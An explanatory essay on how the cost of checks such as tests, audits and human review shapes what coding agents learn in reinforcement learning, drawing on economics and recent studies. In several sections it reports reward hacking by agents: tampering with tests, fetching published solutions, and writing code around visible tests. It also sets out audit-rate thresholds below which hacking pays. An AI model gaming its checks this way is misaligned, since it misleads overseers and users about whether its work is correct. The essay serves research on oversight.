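# How the cost of checking work shapes what autonomous agents learn to optimize

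## The checks, what they cost, and the loops that run them

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads and edits files, runs commands and decides when the work is finished. People who build or use these agents need a way to tell good work from bad. A check is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores the agent's work. Many research papers call it a verifier or an oracle.

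A compiler can check code in seconds, while a careful human reviewer may need an hour. Developers can therefore run quick checks on every attempt an agent makes, but they run slow ones on only a few attempts or none. Since an agent can only respond to checks that somebody runs, the time checking takes may shape what agents learn to do well and what they learn to neglect.

### One feature, five checks

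Suppose an online shop wants its checkout page to accept a discount code, SPRING10, that takes 10 per cent off an order. The agent writes a function that looks up the code and computes the new total, and adds a box to the page for customers to enter the code.

The check that uses the fewest resources is to compile the program and check its types, which confirms that the code is well formed and that each value is of the kind the surrounding code expects. This catches a misspelled function name, or text passed where a number belongs. It would not catch an agent adding 10 per cent instead of subtracting it, because the program would still compile.

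A unit test runs one small piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, an order of 200 with the discount code SPRING10 should come to 180. This test catches the wrong sign. But unit tests usually replace databases and other services with simple stand-ins called test doubles. If the shop's real database stores discount codes in lower case and the agent's test double stores them in capitals, the unit test passes even though no customer can redeem the code.

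An integration test connects the function to a real database and catches the mismatch, but it leaves out the web page and the settings of the live system. An end-to-end test starts the whole shop, drives a browser through a purchase and inspects the receipt. It also catches a box that never appears on the page, or a payment service that still charges the old total. It covers only the purchases that somebody thought to script, so it misses a fault that appears when a customer enters two codes at once if nobody wrote a test for that case.

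*Larger Testing*, Graves's chapter in Google's guide to its own engineering practice, lists the gaps that unit tests leave: test doubles that don't behave like the code they replace, faults that appear only under heavy traffic, inputs the engineer did not imagine, and configuration, which Graves names as the leading cause of Google's major outages.

The last check is a human reviewer, who reads the change. A reviewer may notice that the shop already had a discount function and the agent wrote a second one, or ask whether two codes should combine at all. Google requires review of nearly every change, mainly so that other engineers can understand and maintain the code, and counts correctness as a secondary benefit. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that at Microsoft only about 15 per cent of review comments pointed to a possible defect, while at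 least half concerned long-term maintainability. A reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for an end-to-end test, and could easily miss the lower-case mismatch in the discount code that an integration test would catch every time.

### Cost and strength are different things

Each of the five checks costs more than the one before it. One check is weaker than another if it accepts some wrong work that the other rejects. Checks that cost more are often stronger, but a high-cost check can be weak and a low-cost one can be strong.

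Bender's *Testing Overview*, another chapter of the Google guide, classifies each test separately by size and scope. Size means the resources a test needs. A small test runs in a single process, a medium one runs on a single machine, and a large one has no such limit. Scope means how much code the test validates. A test of a whole server has a broad scope, but it can be small if test doubles stand in for everything outside the process. A test of one date picker on a web page can need an entire browser, even though its scope is narrow.

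Larger tests run less often. Bender recommends roughly 80 per cent unit tests, 15 per cent integration tests and 5 per cent end-to-end tests, and reports that Google teams often reserve large tests for the build and release process so that they do not slow developers down. People run a test suite less often as it gets slower, and some engineers at Google skipped slow tests altogether when submitting changes.

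Early work on training coding agents offers a clearer example of replacing a strong check with one that needs less compute. *SWE-RL* (Yuxiang Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, February 2025) trained a model on real software repairs. Wei and colleagues wrote that running the projects' tests was hard because of the cost of execution and the lack of environments that could run the code. Instead, they used a standard Python function to score each repair by its textual similarity to the one that human developers had merged. This takes almost no compute, and it worked well enough to bring a 70-billion-parameter model to 41 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository issues. But it gives a low score to a correct repair that is written differently and a high score to a near copy in which one changed character breaks the code.

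### Four costs

The price of a check has at least four components, and a check can be cheap in one and ruinous in another.

Before a check can be used, somebody has to write the test, prepare an environment where it runs, and confirm that it measures the right thing. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team, a group at Alibaba, builds checks from GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Their pipeline splits a merged change into the repair and its tests, restores the project to its earlier state, and keeps the resulting check only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. This shows that the check runs and can distinguish those two versions, but not that it matches what the task description asks for. Making a check hard to cheat adds to the cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed 18 people who build or use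 training environments and heard that keeping models from gaming the graders takes extensive iteration. Mechanize argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories should spend at least about $500 on each training task, and predicted a few thousand dollars within a year, though the company has an interest in a high figure.

Each time a check runs, it costs money for machines and electricity. It can also delay the rest of the work, even if it uses little computing. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, added an AI grader to a training run at Xiaomi and found that it needed about 2,000 seconds for each group of attempts. They trained a faster grader, which took about 600 seconds, and ran it while the agent was still attempting other tasks. Running the two at the same time reduces waiting but not computation.

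Human attention is the fourth cost, and it is separate from waiting. At Microsoft, developers spent about six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, while the median change waited about 24 hours for all its approvals. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the attention each change needs. Now that agents write code, attention has become scarcer than time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them, review by other agents alone for 23 per cent, and visible human participation in 16 per cent. The human share is a lower bound, because some people may have read the code without leaving a trace.

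### The agent loop

A check can influence an agent in two ways, through two different loops.

In the agent loop, an agent edits the code, runs a check, reads the output and edits again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and passes the results back. When the agent's unit test returns 220 instead of 180, the harness adds that number to the text the model is working from, and the model's next edit fixes the sign. The model itself hasn't changed, so in a fresh session it is as likely as before to get the sign wrong on a similar task.

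Checks that take little effort make frequent checking possible, but agents do not always use them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, ran seven recent coding models on two benchmarks and counted how often a check followed an edit. Between 6.2 and 13.6 per cent of editing turns were followed by a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent may sensibly make several edits before testing them together, and the count misses any command that the researchers' detector did not recognise.

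### The training loop

In the training loop, the result of the check changes the model. The model attempts a task many times, and a check gives each attempt, or rollout, a numerical score called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Each rollout is a full run of the agent loop, including any tests the agent chooses to run, but the reward normally comes from a check that the trainers run at the end.

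Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an openly published training recipe, uses a typical rule that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's code passes a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The selection mixes fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and cover the newly requested behaviour, with pass-to-pass tests, which confirm that existing features still work.

A common algorithm for the next step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each rollout with the others made for the same task. If rollout *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

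*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to act that way again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Some versions, including the one Dong and colleagues used, leave out the division.

In the discount code example, if the agent makes 16 attempts and four rollouts pass the tests while twelve fail, the mean reward is 0.25. Without the division, each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If one passing rollout reused the shop's existing discount function and another pasted in a second copy, both get +0.75. Dong and colleagues point out that rewards of this kind don't favor the cleaner solution.

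The signal is also coarse because GRPO applies one advantage to every token, or word fragment, that the model wrote during the rollout. As *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) explains, this means GRPO cannot distinguish the tokens that brought about the result from the rest. If the rollout that fixed the discount also deleted an untested safeguard, training encourages the deletion along with the fix.

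A check that gives every rollout the same score provides no training signal. If all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that when most rollouts in a group share a score, the group's contribution to learning shrinks towards zero, however many of the rollouts were wrong. If all 16 attempts had made the lower-case mistake and passed the unit test, training would have neither reinforced nor corrected it.

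Wrong verdicts also do more lasting damage in this loop. If a test accepts a faulty discount function in everyday use, the shop has one faulty function, but the same mistake during training makes the model more likely to write such functions for everyone. Rejecting a correct solution during training makes the model less likely to produce good work.

The two loops also interact. During Together AI's training run, the agent began looking for a project's existing tests and running them before submitting anything. The evidence is a handful of examples rather than a count, but the change makes sense because the reward depended on those tests, so an agent that ran them first would earn the reward more often.

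### An illustrative budget

The effect of price is easiest to see over a whole training run. A laboratory that trains on 128 tasks per step, with 16 rollouts per task, produces 409,600 rollouts in 200 steps. This size is realistic. Dong and colleagues used the same batch size and number of rollouts per task, and over their full runs Together AI made about 102,000 rollouts and the SWE-RL team about 819,000. The prices per check in the table are assumptions.

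| Check on every rollout | Price of one | Total | Waiting time if each step's 2,048 checks run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile | 2 seconds | about 228 machine-hours | about 7 minutes |
| Test suite | 3 minutes | 20,480 machine-hours | 10 hours |
| End-to-end run | 40 minutes | about 273,000 machine-hours | about 5.6 days |
| Human review | $50 | about $20.5 million | depends on the number of reviewers |

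At an assumed 20 cents per machine-hour, the end-to-end run would cost about $55,000, which a large laboratory could pay. The delay is harder to accept. Together AI's entire run of 200 steps took six days, and waiting another 5.6 days for the checks would nearly double that, unless the engineers overlapped the checks with other work.

Human review runs short of attention before it runs short of money. If one review takes half an hour, each training step needs 1,024 hours of reading, about as much as 170 developers review in a week at the Microsoft rate. If a quarter of the rollouts pass the tests and people read only one in fifty of those, the bill falls to about $102,000. An audit is a costly check on a chosen sample of the work that a cheap check has accepted.

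The table leaves out the cost of building the checks, which may be the largest machine cost. Together AI trained on about 4,500 tasks. At Mechanize's $500 each, a set of that size costs $2.25 million. That is roughly $5.50 for every rollout in the illustrative run, compared with about one cent to run the three-minute suite. The $500 covers the whole task, not only its tests, and a laboratory can reuse the set in later runs. Even so, a training run may lack a strong check that would have cost very little to run, because nobody paid to create it.

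### Two accounts of what makes a check useful

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the best-known statement of the link between checking and learning in 2025. Many tasks are far easier to check than to do, as with a sudoku, and Wei's law holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can verify the result. He names five conditions:

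- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict tracks real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions, and does more than pass or fail them.

Speed and parallel checking affect a check's cost, and how closely it tracks quality affects its strength. Wei adds that people can move a task into the favourable class by doing work in advance. Reading a program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but once someone has written thorough test cases, checking any new solution is quick. In terms of the four costs, a high cost of building the check leads to a low cost per run.

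His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers proposed. He also observes that a benchmark that is slow or noisy to check would struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference because hard-to-check tasks were never counted. No measurement supports the word "proportional" either. The broad direction is still plausible, because GRPO can make more updates when it gets more verdicts per day, and those updates are better when the verdicts are more accurate.

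Wei's law compares whole tasks, but much of the trouble with coding agents arises within a single task, where some properties are easy to check and others are not. Wei notes that a website like Instagram takes a team years to write, yet any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. But a layperson can't tell whether it stores passwords safely or whether another engineer could maintain it.

The Qwen Team treats every check as a stand-in for what the user wants and judges it by three criteria. Scalability is whether the check is cheap enough to run as often as training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intention the verdict reflects. Robustness is whether the verdict stays reliable on unusual inputs and as the model gets better at satisfying the check.

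They argue that most existing checks meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model used as a judge is scalable and can assess much more, but a stronger model learns to exploit it. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

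This classification comes from experienced practitioners, but some of its ratings are generous. The same paper reports that agents tampered with tests or fetched the published solution during training. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining the reward without doing the intended task. Unit tests are therefore robust only compared with the other checks. The robustness of human experts is also an assumption, and the Microsoft figures give some reason to doubt it, since they show that few review comments concern defects. The classification is most useful for showing that a check must be scalable to be used in training, so one that is too expensive is ruled out whatever its other strengths.

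### The chain from cost to drift

These observations suggest that the cost of a check determines how often it runs, which in turn determines how much pressure it puts on the agent, through corrections in the agent loop and advantages in the training loop. That pressure would then determine which properties of the work hold up and which drift. A property drifts when it is outside the loop's checks and gets worse while the measured score holds or rises. If so, the discount feature would keep compiling and passing its unit tests as training proceeds, while duplicated functions and fragile settings accumulate.

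Each step in this argument could fail. A check may be absent for reasons other than its running cost. SWE-RL, for example, cites missing environments as well as the cost of execution. A check that runs on every rollout exerts no pressure if every rollout passes. A rare audit might exert considerable pressure if it covers the right cases. Nor must a property drift because nobody checks it. Clear code may be easier to get right, in which case tests for correctness would favour clarity without measuring it.

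Weak checks could also explain the whole pattern. Low-cost checks tend to be weak, so when an agent trained on unit tests writes poor code, the cause may be what the tests fail to cover rather than their low cost. Separating the two explanations takes an experiment that varies how often a check runs, or what it costs, while keeping its strength the same.

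## Theory: why effort moves to the properties that are checked

Economists studied a version of this problem long before coding agents existed. Employers can often measure only some parts of a job well, and they have to decide how much of a worker's pay should depend on those parts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard model of that decision. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

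### An employee with two tasks

The employee in the model divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, *t*<sub>1</sub>, and one that the employer cannot, *t*<sub>2</sub>. Pay is a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured work. Effort also has a private cost, *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>), which counts tiredness and lost time, less any pleasure the employee takes in the work. The employee adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. If both efforts are above zero, this gives two first-order conditions:

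α = ∂*C*/∂*t*<sub>1</sub> and 0 = ∂*C*/∂*t*<sub>2</sub>.

The zero means that the employee earns nothing for the second task but may still do some of it. A teacher on a fixed salary will usually teach some essay writing, because people enjoy a certain amount of their work.

A higher α draws more effort into the measured task. Its effect on the other task depends on the cost function. The tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other more costly, as happens when both compete for the same working day. They are complements if effort on one makes the other easier. A simple cost function covers both cases:

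*C* = ½*t*<sub>1</sub>² + ½*t*<sub>2</sub>² + *k t*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> − *m*(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>).

The tasks are substitutes when *k* = ½ and complements when *k* = −½. Setting *m* = 6 in the first case and *m* = 2 in the second gives both employees the same starting efforts.

| Pay per measured unit (α) | Measured effort, both cases | Unmeasured effort if substitutes | Unmeasured effort if complements |
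|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

A pay rate of 6 reduces effort on the unmeasured task to zero when the tasks are substitutes and doubles it when they are complements. Measured effort is the same in both cases, so an employer who looks only at measured effort can't tell which employee is neglecting the unmeasured task.

The best pay rate differs too. Leaving aside noise in the measurement, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for it is

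α = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × (*C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>),

where *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values to the employer of an extra unit of each effort. The ratio of second derivatives equals *k* in this example. If both kinds of effort are worth 4 per unit, the employer should pay 2 for measured work when the tasks are substitutes and 6 when they are complements.

The most extreme case is when the employee has a single pool of attention and finds it equally hard to give to either task. Any positive α then moves all of it to the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and ignore the measurement, even if it is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom pay for finishing on time, although delays are common and a completion date is easy to check. Commercial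 building contracts often include such clauses, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that remodelling contracts may instead omit them because homeowners change their plans too often for a deadline to hold.

People who train models can't copy the fixed wage, because a model learns nothing from equal rewards. They can stop training earlier, or give the check that is easy to run less weight relative to other rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A software team could do something similar by giving maintenance to an agent whose training never rewarded it for passing tests quickly.

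This model doesn't include the cost of measuring. It represents difficulty of measurement as noise, which is infinite for a task that can't be measured. An agent earns nothing for a property that goes unchecked because a review costs $50, or for one that nobody knows how to check, so the model predicts equal neglect of both. The link to cost comes from the theory of incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) lists costly enforcement among the reasons that contracts leave things out, and draws a parallel with reward functions, which can include only what engineers manage to deploy. On this account, cost explains why some properties are left out of the reward, and effort then moves to the properties that are included.

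### Rewards that omit part of what people value

An employee in the multitask model chooses one division of effort and keeps to it, whereas training continues for hundreds of steps. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an optimizer keeps increasing its reward. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the reward function includes only some of them. A shared constraint limits how high the attributes can go together, so at some point raising one means lowering another. The optimizer raises the reward as far as the constraint permits.

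They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimizer can lower it and use the freed resources on a rewarded attribute to get more reward.

A more general theorem covers cases where the process never settles. If changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any incomplete reward eventually lowers total value below any given level.

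Their worked example is a system that recommends content. Total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16.

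At first, the optimizer uses spare capacity, which raises revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each and total value to 19.5. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which raises total value slightly further, to its maximum of 20, when all four properties stand at 5. The reward can still rise, so the optimizer continues. It finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, the other two at zero, and total value at 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who evaluated the system early on would have seen real gains and no reason to stop.

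Both assumptions need care when applied to a coding agent in training. A rollout has a limited number of steps and tokens, so time spent on documentation can reduce the time left for fixing a failing test. But some properties don't compete. Reusing the shop's existing discount function, for example, saves effort and also avoids duplicate code. The theorem also describes where optimization ends, but laboratories stop after a few hundred steps, possibly while total value is still rising.

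Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the optimizer to change the omitted attributes. Pass-to-pass tests do roughly this for existing features, but only for the behaviour they cover. The other is to revise the reward at regular intervals so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the revisions. It also requires somebody to know the state of the omitted attributes, which means occasionally running a resource-intensive check.

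Giving an agent more tools may widen the gap between what it does and what gets checked. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents and assumes that each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds one thing to evaluate. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 things to evaluate and 20 tools give 210. A team that writes one check per tool covers 18 per cent of them with 10 tools and under 10 per cent with 20. This count probably overstates the problem for software, because one end-to-end test can exercise many interactions at once, though such tests are also the least practical to run during training.

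### When random audits make hacking unprofitable

Whether random audits deter hacking depends on how often they happen and what a caught hack earns. Suppose an undetected hack earns *a*, an honest failure earns *b*, and a hack that an audit catches earns *c*, where *a* is the largest of the three. If auditors examine each accepted rollout with probability *p* and always recognise a hack, hacking earns on average

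(1 − *p*)*a* + *pc* = *a* − *p*(*a* − *c*).

This is less than *b*, the reward for failing honestly, only if

*p* > (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*).

If a caught hack gets the same reward as any other failure, which is the natural choice, then *c* = *b* and the right-hand side equals 1. Hacking then has a higher expected reward than failing at any audit rate below 1, and the same reward if everything is audited. Similarly, a student who gets a zero for either a blank page or copied answers loses nothing by copying.

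In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rewards that show how much the penalty matters. They trained a model on LeetCode programming problems with *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.5, and tried several values of *c*.

| Reward for a caught hack (*c*) | Audit rate above which hacking pays less than failing |
|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as a failure | none; 100% gives a tie |
| 0 | 86% |
| −2.5 | 50% |
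| −11.5 | 20% |

The penalty of −2.5 equals 2*b* − *a*, so a caught hack scores as far below a failure as an undetected hack scores above it. With this penalty, the threshold is always one half. Li and colleagues used it and audited a random third of the accepted rollouts. By the end, hacks made up 46 to 56 per cent of rollouts, about the same as the 53 per cent in a run with no audits. The condition applies only to random audits, and audits aimed at particular groups succeeded with the same budget.

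The condition also compares hacking with failing, whereas GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training discourages hacking when a hack's average reward is below *m*, the mean reward of the honest rollouts. The threshold becomes (*a* − *m*)/(*a* − *c*), with *m* replacing *b* in the numerator. If half of the honest rollouts solve the LeetCode problem, *m* is 2, and the required audit rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent with the penalty of −2.5 and from 100 to 50 per cent with no extra penalty. If no honest rollout succeeds, *m* equals *b* and the original condition holds, so hard tasks need the most auditing.

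Dividing by the standard deviation changes the result again. Li and colleagues consider a group of two rollouts, one a hack and one an honest failure. The division rescales any difference between the two rewards to the same size, so the hack's average advantage is (1 − 2*p*)/√2 for every penalty that puts *c* below *b*. A penalty of 1,000 therefore deters hacking no better than a penalty of 1, and only an audit rate above one half makes hacking less likely.

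The economist Gary Becker introduced this kind of reasoning in 1968 to explain crime, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a pair of AI models. A solver produces work, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The paper's condition for deterrence is equivalent to the one above, but the auditor also learns from rewards, so the cost of an audit directly affects whether it audits. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for catching bad work and loses 2 when the audited work proves honest, and each audit costs 1. Auditing then breaks even when 75 per cent of the work is honest. If more of it is honest, the auditor does better to stop auditing. If the cost of an audit rises to 4, the break-even point falls to 50 per cent, even though the audit is as strong as before.

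Harsher penalties for the solver reduce the amount of auditing needed to hold it at that break-even point, so the auditor checks less often and the share of bad work stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues note that the two models need not settle at this balance, so they adjust the rewards during training. A laboratory can also avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits stop finding bad work, provided it is willing to keep paying for them.

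### How hacks can grow while the score rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with one fixed, imperfect check and no audits. They sort all possible responses into three groups: correct ones, hacks (wrong responses that the check accepts) and rejected ones. They assume that the check never rejects a correct response. The probability of a correct response is then

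acceptance rate × (1 − hacked share),

where the hacked share is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks.

Training on the check raises the acceptance rate but does not limit the hacked share of accepted responses. Suppose a model starts with 60 per cent acceptance and a hacked share of 20 per cent, so 48 per cent of its responses are correct. When acceptance reaches 75 per cent and the hacked share 30 per cent, correctness rises to 52.5 per cent. At 90 per cent acceptance and a hacked share of 50 per cent, correctness falls to 45 per cent, even though the measured score has risen throughout. Correctness falls when the correct fraction of accepted responses shrinks proportionally faster than the acceptance rate grows.

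Two forces determine whether the hacked share grows. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. The second, leakage, depends on what the model learns when it moves away from rejected responses. If the habits that distinguish correct work from rejected work are even more typical of hacks, learning them increases hacks more than correct work. One such habit might be writing code around the visible test cases. Leakage can also be negative, when learning to do the task properly makes hacks less likely.

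The test used a contextual bandit, a simulation in which a policy picks one response to each prompt and receives a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses. Four numbers described each response, and the policy learned how much weight to give them. The simulation used exact gradients, which removed the noise of ordinary training. Every run began with an acceptance rate of two thirds. The runs differed in the initial hacked share and in the features of the rejected responses, which changed the leakage.

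| Initial hacked share | Hack bias at the start | Leakage at the start | Sum | What happened to correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | fell from the start |
| 30% | 1.2 | +1 | +2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 | rose |

The sign of the sum at the start matched the outcome in all five settings, which is good evidence that the mathematics describes the simulation correctly. The three runs that began with a hacked share of 30 per cent did not all end the same way, so the initial share of hacks isn't enough to predict whether they will take over. These results are only weak evidence of how often coding agents meet the harmful conditions, because the researchers chose the features and started with plenty of hacks.

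Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the decline from the training logs alone. Two online shops might train agents with identical tests, none of which covers a customer who enters two discount codes. The discounts should combine at one shop but not at the other. If both shops start from the same model and use the same random numbers, the agents write the same code, receive the same rewards and learn the same things, so the logs are identical. Yet code that combines the discounts is correct at one shop and a hack at the other. A monitor that reads only the logs must give the same answer for both shops, so it will be wrong about one of them.

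Neither more data from the same tests nor a penalty for straying from the original model would help. Any adjustment that makes combined discounts rarer improves the agent for one shop and makes it worse for the other. Only extra information about what is correct can distinguish the two cases, and the proposed correction to training gets that information from audits.

The proof rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible meaning of "correct", so trying to detect hacks can still be useful. A person who reads the second shop's written policy can spot the hack at once, and a language model given the same document might too. But comparing the code with the policy is another check, which also takes work.

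### How far a model resembles an employee

The employee in the multitask model knows the pay scheme and plans around it, but training doesn't require an agent to do either. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Wang and Huang go further and treat the agent as if it were maximizing an objective. They defend this by arguing, as economists often do, that a model of behaviour should be judged by its predictions.

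The two views differ most over hacks that are hard to find. An employee can work out a way to cheat without having tried it, but GRPO can reinforce only what appears in a rollout. The illustrative training run in the previous section had 409,600 rollouts. A hack with a probability of one in 100,000 per rollout would appear about four times. At one in 10 million, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of appearing at all, so an auditor would probably have no instance of it to catch.

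Once a rare hack appears, training can quickly make it more common. If it is the only success among 16 rollouts, its advantage is +0.94 before any division by the standard deviation, compared with +0.5 when half the group passes. The probability of a hack appearing is also not fixed. A capable model that opens the test file may reason its way to a hack that it would almost never have produced by chance, so stronger models may behave more like the employee in this respect.

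Neglect may also work differently in training. The employee cuts back on unmeasured work because effort is tiring, but GRPO does not discourage effort unless the reward includes a length penalty or the rollout hits a limit. If checked and unchecked work do not compete for effort, an unchecked property might stay as it was before training or vary with no consistent direction. It would decline steadily only if something in the training favoured the worse version, for example because a shortcut passes the tests more often.

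Deterrence may work better on AI models than on people. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how the US tax agency selects returns to audit, notes that economic models assume taxpayers know a good deal about the audit rate. There is little evidence on what they do know, and findings on whether audits deter them are mixed. An AI model in training doesn't need to know the rate, because each caught hack leads to an update that directly lowers the probability of similar hacks.

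That mechanism works only during training. In the agent loop, auditing past work can't make a later hack less likely unless somebody changes the instructions or retrains the model.

### Size and speed

None of these results gives the size of the drift in a real system. Wang and Huang describe an agent's priorities with a number λ between 0 and 1, where an agent at 0 pursues what its designers want and an agent at 1 pursues only the score. Suppose two properties matter equally, the agent has 10 units of effort, and the quality of each property grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 5 and 5. If only one property is in the score, with a weight equal to its true importance, an agent with λ = 0.5 spends 8 units on that property and 2 on the other, which lowers total quality by about 5 per cent. With λ = 0.9, the unchecked property gets 0.1 units and the loss is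 23 per cent. The theorem holds in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how large the loss will be.

The theory also can't predict how fast these changes happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that decline eventually comes, but not when. Moya and colleagues' growth condition applies to the model at one moment and may stop holding a few updates later. Their time variable also has no fixed conversion into the steps of a large training run, which uses noisy samples and more complicated update rules.

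Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for many properties of code, because it depends on whether they are substitutes or complements for passing tests. Wang and Huang's main proof excludes complements by assuming that each unit of effort improves only one property. In software, whether a property is a substitute or a complement may depend on the time horizon. Adding a second copy of the discount function can be the quickest way to pass the current tests, but it makes the discount rules harder to change later. An agent rewarded at the end of the first task isn't penalized for that later difficulty.

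## Timing and design studies: which checks training systems run

The theory so far assumes a reward that includes some properties of the work and leaves out others. Finding out whether the cost of checking determines which properties are included requires looking at real training systems, and engineers have begun to publish relevant timings and design decisions.

### Where the time goes

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) timed 7,680 rollouts of a 9-billion-parameter model learning to repair real repositories. The agent worked for an average of 2,308 seconds, or about 38 minutes. Scoring the finished repair took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on whether the reward came from the project's tests, a language model that read the repair, or a language model that explored the repository before judging. The exploring model was the slowest, taking 7.2 per cent of the total time.

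Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, found a similar share with smaller models limited to 300 seconds of working time. They compared their own lighter form of isolation with a baseline that ran each attempt in a container, a sealed package holding the project and all the software it needs.

| Set-up | Preparing the environment | Agent's work | Check | Check's share of the total |
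|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, three checks | not listed separately | 2,308 s | 41–180 s | 2–7% |
| Yuan and colleagues, containers | 89–91 s | 252–277 s | 15–16 s | about 4% |
| Yuan and colleagues, lighter isolation | 23–24 s | 228–267 s | 10–11 s | about 4% |

Preparing a container took more than five times as long as running the tests. The lighter isolation cut about 66 seconds from each attempt, more than dropping the tests would have saved.

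Checking takes a larger share of training time in contest programming, where the model writes a single answer and has no repository to explore. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on such problems and spent 66 per cent of the time writing answers, 13 per cent checking them and 21 per cent updating the model. Moving the problems that produce very long answers into separate batches shortened the writing stage, and checking rose to nearly 22 per cent of the time, partly because each test could run for up to 30 seconds and about 5 per cent of cases hit that limit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cut the time to check a batch of 1,024 contest programs from 1,172 seconds to 416 by computing the rewards asynchronously.

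A check can therefore take a larger share of the time just because the work it scores gets shorter. It takes a smaller share when agents work for hours, unless their tests grow too.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of creating an environment, running the agent's commands and collecting the output, excluding the model's computation and the reward. The study ran identical scripted commands in single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers managed by the scheduling system Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. For a trivial task, start times varied up to 110-fold. For a task that cloned a repository, patched it and ran tests, the gap between virtual machines and hosted sandboxes shrank to about 1.9-fold.

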